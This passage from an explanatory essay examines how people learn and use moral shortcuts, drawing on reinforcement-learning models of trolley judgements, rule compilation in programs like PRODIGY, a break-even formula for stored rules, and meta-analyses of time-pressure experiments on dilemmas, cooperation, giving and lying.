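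Crockett added a third system, called Pavlovian, which makes people approach good things and withdraw from bad ones by reflex. People can learn which things predict good or bad outcomes, but the reflex itself is fixed. When they expect something terrible, it tends to stop them from acting at all. Holding back is generally a good strategy when some of the available actions might end badly.

On this view, each system gives every action a value. The values for each action are added, and a formula called softmax turns the totals into probabilities, so an action with a higher total is more likely but not certain. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that doing nothing has a total of 0, and that pushing the man gets +4 from model-based control, −2 from model-free control and −3 from the Pavlovian system. The total for pushing is −1, and in the simplest version of the formula the person pushes 27% of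 the time. Now suppose that she can instead drop the man through a trapdoor by flipping a switch. If the model-based value is still +4, but the model-free value is 0 and the Pavlovian value is −2, the total is +2 and she flips the switch 88% of the time. People do accept the trapdoor more readily than the push, although the outcomes are the same.

They are even more willing to divert the trolley onto a side track where the man happens to be standing. Crockett explains this by "pruning", a reflex that cuts short a line of thought when it reaches something horrible. Suppose that saving five people is worth +5, that one death is worth −1, and that pruning removes 80% of the value of everything on the affected branch. In the side-track case, the man's death is on its own branch, so pruning shrinks only the death, and diverting the trolley is worth 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. With the trapdoor, the five survive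 only because the man's body stops the trolley. The good outcome follows the bad one on the same branch, so pruning shrinks both, and the action is worth only 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 0.8.

This ingenious explanation doesn't require people to know the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. It also implies that people accept diverting the trolley partly because they have stopped thinking about the man on the track. That would be a strange basis for a moral principle, although it wouldn't prove the principle wrong.

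### Disliking an act and judging it wrong

Ayars's main objection to both proposals is that people dislike many things without thinking them wrong. She imagines Sam, who goes to the same coffee shop every morning until an armed robber bursts in and threatens the customers. His prediction error is enormous, and he may never want to enter a café again. But he won't feel guilty if he does, or disapprove of other people who drink coffee there. The participants who pointed fake guns disliked doing it, but presumably didn't think it was wrong either.

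She concludes that something else must turn an aversion into a moral judgement, and suggests that it is recognising that the act breaks a moral rule. Perhaps the footbridge judgement requires both the rule and the aversion. This mixed account would still give stored values a role, but it would lose much of the appeal of Cushman's theory, which was meant to explain moral judgements using only ordinary learning and an understanding of harm. The research on stage knives can't show which account is right, because people who believe strongly in rules against harm may both dislike pretend stabbing and reject pushing the man, without either attitude causing the other.

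Ayars also finds little evidence that people's moral judgements depend on their learning histories. Boys fight more than girls and watch more violence, yet among 8,778 people who answered dilemmas online, men were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person for several. The same study found little or no difference between cultures, religions or levels of education. Children as young as three condemn pushing the man. Cushman's theory also predicts that an unusual way of pushing will seem less bad than a typical one, but people objected just as much when the pusher used a long pole.

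The comparison of men and women is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the update rule, a stored value moves towards the typical result of an action and then stays near it, so the number of experiences soon makes little difference. In the example above, hitting has a value of −6.9 after ten tellings-off and −7.9 after twenty. A boy who has been in twice as many fights as his sister could therefore have almost the same aversion to hitting as she does. Ayars mentions a similar reply, that a little exposure might be enough for nearly everyone, and says evidence for such a threshold would help the theory. A better test would compare people whose experiences had different results, such as children whose parents punished pushing and children whose parents laughed at it. Experimenters can also create the learning history themselves, as some have done with moral versions of a laboratory game called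 the two-step task.

Ayars's last objection concerns harm as a means. Cushman suggested that stored values can attach to goals as well as movements, and that the goal "harm a person" has led to worse results in the past than the goal "divert a train". Ayars replies that someone who diverts the train also knows that doing so will harm a person. Cushman would have to show either that model-free learning ignores foreseen side effects or that intended harm usually has worse results than harm that is only foreseen. The second seems doubtful, because a child who pulls a toy off a crowded shelf, knowing that the others will fall and break, also gets told off. The objection applies much less to Crockett's explanation, which relies on pruning.

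These arguments make it unlikely that a compiled moral value is only a number attached to an act, though Ayars doesn't regard any of them as conclusive. A person who opposes racism may have such a number, but she can also say what is wrong with racism, recognise it in a form she hasn't seen before, and tell it apart from things she merely dislikes.

### Storing part of an answer

People can also store conclusions they reach along the way and use them to answer new questions. Many theories of reasoning treat each question as if the person had never thought about anything similar. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argue that starting afresh each time would be very wasteful, and that people instead practise "amortised inference", reusing earlier results across related questions. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*,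 had already designed algorithms that do extra computation in advance to answer a wide range of later questions quickly.

Gershman and Goodman told 146 people about an army whose enemy was trying to bribe its officers. An officer had a 70% chance of defecting if his superior defected and a 30% chance if his superior stayed loyal. In an easier question, participants learned what two junior officers had done and judged whether their immediate superior would defect. In a harder one, they judged whether the general at the top would defect. Answering the easier question was a useful step towards answering the harder one.

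When people answered the easier question first, their answers to it correlated weakly (0.28) with their answers to the harder one. The correlation disappeared when the harder question came first. In a second experiment, with 134 people, participants answered the harder question faster, relative to a similar comparison question, if they had already answered the easier one.

The task did not involve morality and the effects were modest, but the first experiment suggests that people carry their mistakes forward along with their conclusions. If a receptionist once decided that guests give up their claim to anything they leave behind, she will misjudge what to do with wallets, umbrellas and phone chargers alike. She can also correct all of these judgments by changing her mind once. If she had stored a separate model-free value for each object, she would have to correct them one at a time.

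Nobody can store everything, so Gershman and Goodman discuss what is worth keeping. A complicated conclusion saves more work but takes up more memory, and there is no point in storing it if people can easily derive it from simpler conclusions they have already stored. Answers to common questions are more worth storing than answers to rare ones. By this reasoning, people should have ready views about promises and borrowed money, but should have to think harder about whether to tell a dying relative about a family scandal.

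### When a rule costs more than it saves

Computer scientists ran into the drawbacks of storing results in the 1980s, when they built programs that solved problems by searching through possible moves. To save time, the programs turned the results of a search into rules for later use, a process called knowledge compilation. One program, Soar, did this by "chunking", or storing the solution to part of a problem as a new rule. Another, PRODIGY, worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a rule about which choices to make or avoid.

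Steven Minton, who developed PRODIGY's learning methods, noticed that learning could make such programs slower. Francis and Ram explain how this "utility problem" arises in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*. At every step of its search, the program has to check every rule against the current situation. The more rules it has learned, the longer this takes, until the time spent checking "swamps" the time the rules save.

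In a made-up example, a program without rules examines 1,000 positions, using 1 unit of computation on each, for a total of 1,000 units. With a good set of learned rules, it examines only 100 positions, but at each one it also has to check every rule, which takes 0.05 units per rule. With 100 rules, the total is 100 × (1 + 5) = 600 units. With 180 rules, the total is back to 1,000 units, and with 200 rules it is 1,100, so the program would use less computation without the rules.

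Francis and Ram show that programs can resist this problem by looking things up less often. A case-based program finds one similar past problem and adapts its solution, so it searches its memory once per problem rather than at every step. In the example, searching 200 stored cases once would add 10 units instead of 1,000. They also note that on some parallel machines, search time might grow so slowly that swamping never happens. Human memory may be closer to this, since people don't seem to run through all their principles before returning an umbrella. But an employee who has to consult a 400-page code of conduct before each email has much the same problem as PRODIGY.

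Minton's solution was to keep a rule only if the total benefit of using it outweighed the total effort of testing whether it applied (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987, *Acquiring effective search control rules*). PRODIGY tracked both and discarded rules that took more effort to test than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, reports that it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated, and that it then solved problems two to three times as fast. The problems involved stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* addresses a different part of the problem, individual rules that are slow to check. It proves that in a modified version of Soar, using a learned rule never takes more work than the problem solving it replaces.

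Zito-Wolf points out that all these programs only restate their existing knowledge in a form that is quicker to use. Compilation can't add knowledge that was missing from the original reasoning, so a rule built on a false belief will produce the same mistake faster. Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from choices that had failed or interfered with another goal, and comparatively few came from successes. Zito-Wolf cites later work that traces this pattern to the particular problems PRODIGY solved, so it may not carry over to morality, even though many everyday moral rules are prohibitions.

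### A break-even calculation

The charity policy described earlier paid for itself by the thirteenth appeal, but that sum left out mistakes. A fuller version says that it pays to store a moral rule when

n(d − r − eL) > K

where *n* is the number of decisions the rule will cover, *d* is the time it takes to deliberate about one of them, and *r* is now the time it takes to find and apply the rule. The added error rate *e* is how much more often the rule goes wrong than deliberation would. *L* is the loss from each error, converted into minutes, and *K* is the time it takes to learn or work out the rule.

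Suppose that deliberating takes 10 minutes and using the rule takes 0.1. The rule took 300 minutes to learn, and it adds errors in 2% of cases, each as bad as losing 60 minutes. Each use then saves an average of 10 − 0.1 − 1.2 = 8.7 minutes, which makes up for the learning time by the 35th decision. If the rule adds errors in 20% of cases, errors lose an average of 12 minutes per decision, more than the 9.9 minutes the rule saves, so it never makes up for the learning time. It can do so only if it adds errors in fewer than 16.5% of cases.

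Changing the figures brings out a few other points:

- If deliberating takes only one minute, the original rule never pays, because its errors alone cost 1.2 minutes per decision.
- If deliberation is the less reliable method, perhaps because it gives people room to make excuses, *e* is negative. At −2%, the rule pays from the 28th decision.
- If the world changes, a good rule can use up its own savings. Suppose that the error rate is 2% for 50 decisions and then jumps to 20%. By then the rule has saved 135 minutes overall, but it now loses 2.1 minutes each time, and after another 65 decisions the person would have been better off without it.

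In the last case, using the rule would feel no different. It would still take six seconds, and she would notice the change only if she heard about her mistakes or stopped to review the rule.

*L* is the hardest number to supply because it requires measuring a harm such as betraying a friend in lost hours, and many people would deny that the two can be compared. The formula also uses averages, so it can favor a rule that saves a little time every day but very occasionally ruins someone's life.

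### How many people, and how far ahead

So far, deliberation has been a single block of time. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, divide its cost into two parts. Breadth, *b*, is the number of parties that someone keeps track of, plus the number of relationships between them. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead she looks. In their basic model, the cost is

Cost = c·b + k·b·H^p

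where *c* and *k* are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. The first term covers representing everyone, and the second covers working out what happens to them step by step. With a fixed budget, considering more people means looking less far ahead. If *c*, *k* and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 60, someone can look eleven steps ahead with a breadth of 5, five steps with a breadth of 10, and only two with a breadth of 20.

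Kanwal and colleagues use this to redescribe familiar moral theories as ways of allocating limited computation. Utilitarians use it for breadth. Contractualists, who ask whether an act could be justified to each person it affects, consider few people in great depth. Deontologists save effort by ruling some actions out before comparing the rest. Virtue requires the least computation when a person acts, with a depth of zero, because a virtuous person follows a policy that links situations directly to actions. She did the computation earlier, while learning the policy. Kanwal and colleagues say this works well under extreme time pressure but is sensitive to context. They call their versions of the theories caricatures, and a follower of Aristotle would surely object that their version of virtue omits the ability to perceive what is unusual about a case.

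Their worked example concerns an online platform with five users: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. Extreme views spread through the network. Sanctioning a user makes his views milder at once but also causes resentment, which spreads and fades slowly. The platform can sanction only the extremists, or the extremists and the connector. The model scores each option by how polarised and divided the users become, and scores closer to zero are better:

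| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sees that sanctioning the connector stops extreme views from reaching the moderates. She doesn't see his resentment, which later spreads to everyone he is linked to. She therefore chooses the worse option, whose long-run value is about 0.32 below that of the best action, a difference called "regret". Looking ten steps ahead would have been enough to avoid this mistake. It is a serious one, but doing nothing would have been worse, with a score of −1.348.

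Too little breadth can produce the same loss. If the moderator lumps the connector together with the extremists as "troublemakers", she has to treat all three alike and can't sanction only the extremists, however far ahead she looks. Grouping just the two extremists and keeping the connector separate would take less effort than tracking everyone individually and would do no harm.

These results follow from Kanwal and colleagues' assumptions that the moderator knows exactly what is good for the users and how the network behaves, and that she finds the best plan her budget allows. They chose the figures for resentment and influence as illustrations, so the example shows that looking only a short way ahead can reverse a moral decision, but not how often this happens on real platforms. For someone with a poor model of the world, looking further ahead may just multiply errors, as it would have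 for Gigerenzer's investors. The model also can't be used to test whether its measure of welfare is right, or whether people who disagree about morality share the same values and differ only in how they spend their effort.

The worked example also leaves out virtue, the strategy that depends on stored values, but a simple version is easy to add. Suppose a moderator has learned to punish only people who have broken the rules themselves. If the connector has only passed things on, she leaves him alone and gets the best long-run result without looking ahead, while her colleague thinks two steps ahead and gets it wrong. Her habit could contain lessons from hundreds of earlier disputes whose full effects took months to appear. But if she moved to a platform where users forgot their grievances overnight, sanctioning the connector might become the better choice, and she couldn't tell that from her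 habit.

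## Experiments that limit time or attention

Applying a stored value takes very little time or attention, while working out an answer takes a good deal of both. Psychologists have used this difference to find out which moral answers people can give with little time or attention. They ask some people to choose under a deadline, or while keeping something else in mind, and compare their answers with those of people who can think freely. The pressure should leave an answer unchanged unless it depends on deliberation, in which case people should reach it more slowly or less often, and fall back on whatever answer they had ready.

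A receptionist who returns lost wallets out of habit would probably still return them while trying to remember an eight-digit booking number. If she returns them only because she works out each time that the owner's loss matters more than her gain, remembering the number would probably interfere with that reasoning, and she would return slightly fewer wallets.

### Methods and their faults

Researchers mainly use four methods:

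| Method | What participants do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Answer within about ten seconds, while others have to wait before answering | Many miss the deadline, and some may not take in the question |
| Second task ("cognitive load") | Remember a pattern of dots or a string of characters while deciding | The task may leave enough attention for deliberation |
| Tiring people out ("ego depletion") | Do something demanding, or go without sleep, before deciding | The effect may not exist |
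| Instructions | Follow advice to trust their feelings, or to think carefully | They may guess what the experimenter wants |

Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, explains why ego depletion is in doubt. When analysts pool the experiments and correct for failed experiments that journals didn't publish, the effect may disappear. Critics reply that these analyses include experiments in which nobody checked whether participants' self-control had suffered.

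Some researchers ask each person the same question twice, first under time pressure and then without a time limit, to see whether they change their minds. But people tend to stick to what they have already said. Researchers can account for this by adding a group who answer only once, without a time limit.

Excluding people who miss the deadline can make time pressure seem to increase generosity even when it changes nobody's choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people in a group of 100 would share their money whether or not they had to hurry. Forty of the 100 miss the deadline, including only ten of the sharers, perhaps because people who want to keep the money take longer to justify it to themselves. If the researchers exclude everyone who was late, 40 of the remaining 60 people share, or 67%, compared with 50% in a similar group without a deadline. Keeping the latecomers in the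 analysis avoids this mistake but dilutes any real effect, since those people did have time to think.

### Trolley dilemmas

The psychologist Joshua Greene hypothesised that deontological judgements rely on intuition and utilitarian ones on deliberation. Greene and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment* by having 82 participants judge dilemmas while searching for digits. If utilitarian judgements need deliberation, participants should have made fewer of them under this load. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports that the load had no effect on which judgements they made. It did slow utilitarian judgements by about three-quarters of a second, but not deontological ones.

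Greene and colleagues took the delay as direct evidence that utilitarian judgement involves controlled thinking. This is reasonable, because people who can take a little longer may well do so rather than change their answer. But the theory had predicted that the answers would change, so a difference in speed is weaker support for it.

According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, time pressure has made utilitarian judgements rarer in some later studies and more common in others, and has made no difference in the rest. Sometimes the result depends on whether killing one person saves five people or 500. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found the reverse of Greene's prediction among 119 Japanese students. The students gave utilitarian answers 52.9% of the time when they judged intuitively, 43.7% when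 they deliberated and 37.0% after a group discussion. The experiments in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* also partly contradicted Greene's prediction. Cognitive load made utilitarian choices more common in dilemmas about acting but made no difference in dilemmas about failing to act.

Most of these experiments had too few participants to detect a modest effect, so pooling them helps. Across 68 studies from 44 papers, with 14,003 participants, people with more opportunity to deliberate gave slightly more utilitarian answers, by an average of 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Small studies that contradicted Greene also seem to be missing from the journals. Two standard corrections for this turn the average slightly negative, at −0.02 and −0.11, although the method that gives the second figure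 tends to overcorrect. The effect was no clearer in dilemmas like the footbridge case, which Greene considers the best test.

Fahrenwaldt and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive deontology?*, gathered 731 effects from 139 studies, including unpublished ones, and found a small effect in Greene's favour. The odds of a deontological judgement were 1.18 times as high when people relied on intuition (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.26).

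The estimates behind these conclusions are close, even though the conclusions sound opposed. An odds ratio of 1.18 corresponds to roughly 0.09 standard deviations. If half of people gave the deontological answer after deliberating, about 54% would give it intuitively on this estimate, and about 53% on the estimate from the 68 studies. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues had more data and therefore a narrower interval, which excludes zero, while the other interval just touches it. The choice of studies also matters, because with an average this small, a slightly different set could easily change whether the interval excludes zero. The analysis of 68 studies covered only judgements about what people should do, and left out studies that asked participants what they would do.

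Even a reliable shift of this size would be hard to interpret. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) object that researchers infer how people reasoned from the answers they gave, counting those who would divert the trolley as utilitarian reasoners and those who wouldn't as deontological ones. That inference is sound only if everyone reasons in one of these two ways and never makes a mistake.

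Slips can look like a change in moral judgment. Suppose a second task makes one person in five choose at random. If 70% of people would normally sacrifice the one in a dilemma, the figure falls to 66%, and the researchers conclude that intuition is deontological. If only 30% would normally do so, it rises to 34%, and they conclude that intuition is utilitarian. In both cases, the second task has only added noise. This might explain some of the disagreement between experiments, since the share of people who would normally sacrifice the one varies widely between the dilemmas they use.

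Researchers can also test the theory by comparing people who reason well with people who don't. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies with 4,204 participants. Better and more reflective reasoners leaned towards utilitarian answers, and lower concern about harm didn't explain this. But *Bright mind, moral mind?* describes three studies in which intelligence was unrelated to utilitarian answers. Perhaps a taste for reflection matters more than ability. Reflective people also differ from others in many ways, so these comparisons can't show that thinking harder would change a given person's answer.

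### Noticing that five is more than one

Greene's theory implies that people who quickly refuse to sacrifice someone may never have considered the lives they could have saved. Białek and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Dual processes and moral conflict* by reversing some dilemmas. In the reversed trolley case, pulling the lever kills five people and saves one, so both the rule against killing and the number of deaths count against pulling it. Someone who thinks only "don't kill" should find the original and reversed versions equally easy.

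In the first of three studies, 261 people each judged four dilemmas, two of them reversed, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7, all while remembering a pattern of dots. Half of them had a simple pattern, and the rest had five dots scattered over a grid of sixteen squares. Earlier research had shown that remembering a pattern like the second takes up the attention that deliberation needs.

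People who refused to make the sacrifice were less confident in the usual version than in the reversed one. The number of lives at stake evidently bothered them, even though they didn't act on it. The harder dot pattern didn't reduce this difference in any of the studies. Białek and De Neys conclude that people have two intuitions in these cases, one against killing and one for saving more lives, and feel the conflict without having to deliberate.

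When the psychologist Gregory Koop tracked people's mouse movements as they answered moral dilemmas on a screen, the pointer veered towards the option they were about to reject, and did so about equally whether they chose the utilitarian or the deontological answer. In 2019, Bago and De Neys asked people to answer each dilemma twice, first under pressure and then with time to think. Most people who gave a utilitarian answer the second time had also given one the first time.

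People can therefore act on concern for outcomes as quickly as on respect for a rule, at least when they are told what the outcomes will be. The dilemmas state exactly who will die under each option, so participants don't have to make predictions, which is the part of model-based control that takes the most work. A hospital manager deciding whether to close a ward has to estimate the deaths herself, and these experiments provide no evidence that she could do so while also doing the dot-memory task.

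### Cooperation

Participants lose nothing by their answers to trolley dilemmas, so economists prefer games played for real money, such as the public goods game. Suppose four strangers have $10 each and can put any part of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with $20, but a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar she puts in. A player who keeps her $10 while the other three put in everything leaves with $25.

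In 2012, the psychologist David Rand, with Greene and Martin Nowak, reported that people who had to decide quickly contributed more money than people who had to wait. This led to the social heuristics hypothesis, which is that people learn a habit of cooperating in daily life, where cooperation tends to benefit them because they usually meet again and can reward or punish one another. They bring this habit into the laboratory, where they will never meet the other players. If they have time to think, some realise that they can keep the money without consequences.

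The hypothesis treats cooperation as a stored response that persists after the reason for it is gone, like the lever-pressing of the rats described earlier, which were no longer hungry. It predicts that promoting intuition should increase cooperation where it can't benefit the cooperator, but not where it might, since there deliberation gives no clear reason to stop. A pooled analysis of early experiments supported this prediction. Cooperation that couldn't benefit the cooperator was 17.3% higher with intuition, while there was no reliable difference in the other games. Rand later pooled 31 studies with 13,447 people and found that intuition increased cooperation among both men and women.

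Other researchers suspected that missed deadlines were producing the effect. In 2013, Tinghög and colleagues ran five studies in which they kept everyone, and found no effect of time pressure. Rand and his colleagues replied that the 2012 result held up with the latecomers included. To settle the matter, 21 laboratories repeated one of the original experiments in 2017 and published their plans in advance. About two-thirds of the participants who were supposed to hurry missed the deadline. The table gives the increase in cooperation with intuition, in percentage points:

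| Evidence | Only people who kept to the rules | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 2012 | 15.3 | 8.6 |
| Replication in 21 laboratories, 2017 | 10.4 | −0.4 |
| Pool of early experiments of several kinds | 6.1 | 4.2 |

The replication looks much like the invented example of the 100 people. The effect is large among people who met the deadline, but it disappears when the analysis also includes those who missed it.

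A newer meta-analysis adds the replication and many other experiments, and excludes no participants. The average increase in cooperation falls to 2.2 points, and nearly all of it comes from six experiments in which people were told to rely on emotion rather than reason. Those instructions increased cooperation by about 15 points. Without the six experiments, the average increase is 1 point, which is not reliably different from zero. A single experiment would need about 50,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

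Participants who were told to follow their hearts probably took it as a hint to be nice, which a ten-second deadline doesn't give. It is also possible, though less likely, that only those six experiments really made people rely on intuition.

Rand has defended the hypothesis by arguing that many experiments fail because participants break the rules or don't understand the game. But studies in which more people kept to the time limit haven't found larger effects, and the 2017 replication found no effect even among people who understood the game. His other defence is based on a 2014 paper, in which he and his colleagues found the effect only among people who had never played such a game before. A habit from daily life might well fade once someone has learned how these games work, and many people who take part in online experiments have played dozens of them. That would be a good reason to test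 the habit directly, as some researchers have done by giving people different experiences before they play.

### Giving money away

The dictator game doesn't involve cooperation, because one person decides how much of her money to give to someone else. In *Altruism, fast and slow?*, Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020) pooled 22 experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that promoting intuition had almost no effect on giving.

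An average effect of zero could hide opposite effects that cancel out, if intuition makes generous people give more and selfish people give less. Fromell and colleagues looked for such differences in the pooled data and ran a new experiment designed to avoid such cancelling, but found little evidence that this explained the result. Rand and others had suggested that intuition makes women more generous, because people expect women to be generous and women learn to meet that expectation. Fromell and colleagues' analysis didn't support that either.

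### Lying

In a typical experiment on honesty, participants roll a die in private and earn more money for reporting higher numbers. If people had simply stored the rule "don't lie", giving them a second task or a deadline would not affect their honesty, or would increase it by leaving them less chance to find an excuse.

Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, pooled 73 results on how many people lie, from 12,711 participants, and 50 results on how much they lie. When the lie harmed only an abstract victim, such as a research budget, promoting intuition increased both how many people lied and how much they lied. The first effect is about as large as if 40% of people lied after deliberating and 49% lied intuitively, which is much larger than any effect in the pooled dilemma studies. When the lie harmed a concrete person, promoting intuition had no significant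 effect.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people have a quick selfish impulse to lie and a quick impulse not to hurt anyone, and that the two cancel out when the victim is identifiable. An employee might then round up her travel expenses without much thought, but hesitate to take the same amount from a colleague's purse. This explanation also fits the lost-wallet study, in which people were more likely to write to the owner if the wallet contained a key.

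Far fewer of the experiments had concrete victims, so a real effect could have been missed in those, and results varied widely between experiments. But the findings still count against the idea that honesty is a single compiled value that works equally well everywhere. For many people, it seems to depend on being able to picture someone who would lose out.

### Self-preservation

Capraro reviewed experiments on all these subjects and on reciprocity, meaning how people repay good and bad treatment. He concludes that intuition mainly favours heuristics related to self-preservation. People avoid being harmed, dislike ending up with less than someone else, and avoid harming others, especially if they might put themselves at risk by doing so.

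The last of these can work against a person's immediate interest. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who turns down $2 out of $10 loses $2, but she also prevents the other player from getting $8. Outside the laboratory, a reputation for refusing bad deals might protect her from being offered more of them.

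Capraro accepts the social heuristics hypothesis that people have internalised responses that served them well elsewhere. But Rand expects those responses to be a general readiness to cooperate, while Capraro expects caution, which may lead to kindness or selfishness depending on the situation. The large effect on lying to abstract victims and the reluctance to push a man off a footbridge both fit Capraro's view more easily. However, he worked out the pattern from existing results, so those results can't independently test it. Several of the effects are also small enough that the next pooled analysis could change them.

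### Cheap answers and people's own values

If Capraro is right, people's quickest responses protect them, but they might not approve of these responses on reflection. The experiments can't show whether people would approve, because they measure only how much thought an answer takes.

Two women might each put $8 into the common pot when they have to hurry and $3 when they have time. One of them cares a lot about fairness, and her quick choice fit her values. She later feels that when she had time, she talked herself out of doing her share, like the advisors who looked at their commission before the evidence. The other thinks that she owes strangers in a laboratory nothing, and that her $8 was a misfire because she gave it only by treating them like her neighbours. Their choices are identical, so a researcher could tell the two apart only by finding out what each of them values, ideally at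 another time, when she has no money at stake.

The small average effects are also ambiguous. They could mean that people's ready answers already agree with what they would decide after thinking, which would support relying on moral heuristics. They could equally mean that people use their ready answers even when they have time to think, in which case neither group in the experiments was deliberating. Or some people may change their minds in one direction and some in the other, leaving the average the same. Only experiments that ask the same person twice can detect this. Most people in the unhurried groups also had only seconds or minutes to think, whereas the woman in the earlier example spent an evening on her policy for charity appeals.

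## Experiments on how moral shortcuts are learned

Researchers study how people learn moral shortcuts by controlling what happens after each choice and observing how later choices change. Their main tool is the two-step task, which distinguishes people who rely on the stored values of actions from people who predict the actions' outcomes. Time pressure can reveal the answers people have ready, but not how they learned them.

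### The two-step task

In one version, a participant chooses between two images, A and B. Image A leads to a blue zone about 70% of the time and to a yellow zone otherwise, and image B does the reverse. In either zone she chooses again between two pictures, and may then get an electric shock. The risk of a shock from each picture changes gradually during the session, so she has to keep learning.

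Suppose she picks A, lands in the yellow zone, which is unusual, and gets a shock. With model-free control, she lowers the value of A, because she chose it and something bad followed, so she is more likely to pick B next time. With model-based control, she concludes that the yellow zone is dangerous at the moment. Since A usually keeps her out of it, she picks A again. After a common transition, both kinds of control favour the same choice, so only the rare ones tell them apart:

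| What happened last time | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, no shock | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common transition, shock | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no shock | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, shock | Switch | Repeat |

Most people combine model-free and model-based learning, so researchers estimate a weight for each person, from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based).

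### Shocks for oneself and for a stranger

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) used this task to study how people learn to avoid hurting someone else. Each participant first waved a gloved hand to a stranger on the other side of a door, so the participant knew the stranger was real but not who he was. The shocks counted toward the participant's total in half the trials and toward the stranger's in the other half. The researchers told participants that each person would receive a tenth of their total shocks at the end. The analysis covered 36 people and 9,792 choices.

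The average weight on predictions was 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. So if stored values and predictions favoured different images by the same margin, the average participant would lean slightly towards the prediction when choosing for themselves and slightly towards the stored value when choosing for the stranger.

The difference came mainly from what people did after a shock. They were more likely to switch images when their last choice had led to a shock for the stranger than when it had led to one for themselves, whether the transition was common or rare. They seem to have planned about as much for the stranger as for themselves, which is evidence against the idea that they put less effort into avoiding someone else's pain. They also took as long to decide, and rated the stranger's shocks as just as unpleasant as their own.

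Lockwood and colleagues suggest that avoiding harm to others may become a habit especially quickly because it matters so much in social life. But the sample of 36 people was small, and the difference between the two weights was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.74), so the true difference could be negligible or fairly large. Relying on stored values also did not harm the stranger, because simulated learners of both kinds incurred about the same number of shocks in this version of the task. The result might be different for a partner or a sister, whose preferences are easier to predict than a stranger's.

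The researchers also looked for links with moral judgement. People who objected most strongly to harming one person to help several were more model-free when choosing for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), as Crockett's and Cushman's theories predict. Signs of model-free learning also went with condemning acts that cause a lot of suffering, which fits those theories less well. If stored values make certain acts feel bad in themselves, model-free learners should instead condemn acts that are unpleasant to perform. Both analyses were exploratory, and the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

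### Learning which strategy to trust

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, proposed that people learn about ways of deciding as well as about particular options. If someone breaks a promise because the benefits seem to outweigh the harm, and it ends badly, she may come to trust that kind of reasoning less. That could then affect unrelated choices, such as whether to lie to a friend. Learning to avoid image A wouldn't help with such a choice.

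Four experiments with 2,328 people tested this. Each person read 13 realistic dilemmas, making a choice in each and learning its outcome before reading the next. In one dilemma, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear is blocking the ladder to the deck. A moral rule forbids pushing him off, while cost-benefit reasoning favours it, because the people below will otherwise drown.

For half the participants, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly. If they pushed the man, everyone else escaped, and if they didn't, everyone drowned. For the other half, the outcomes were reversed. If they left the man alone, he soon stumbled off by himself and the others climbed out, but if they pushed him, he pulled the ladder down with him. The rule required acting in some dilemmas and not acting in others, so participants couldn't do well by always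 saying yes or always saying no.

In the first experiment, when the cost-benefit option worked, the share of people choosing it rose from 52% in the first dilemma to 68% in the last. When following rules worked, that share fell from 56% to 44%. The same pattern appeared in people's choices in the other experiments, but the effect on their moral judgements was weaker and less consistent.

The lessons also carried over to other measures. The table gives the difference between the two groups afterwards, in standard deviations:

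| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of harming some people to help more | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Agreement with rule-based morality | not measured | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Donations to the cost-benefit charity | not measured | 0.17 | not significant |

In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two medical charities. One promoted trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to develop vaccines faster, and the other supported conventional research. Participants who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity an average of £97.70, compared with £86.73 from the others. The researchers later carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision.

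Participants might have guessed what the experimenters wanted, so the fourth experiment took its final measures about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study by different researchers. The effects on convictions and donations persisted among people whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned about strategies.

This makes guessing an unlikely explanation, but selecting people by how they responded to the training weakens the comparison. People may have been easier to teach when the approach that worked, whether cost-benefit reasoning or following rules, was one they already liked. If so, the successful learners in the two groups would have differed from the start. The comparisons in the table avoid this problem because they include everyone in each group. They show a clear effect on approval of harming some to help more, but only small effects on the other measures.

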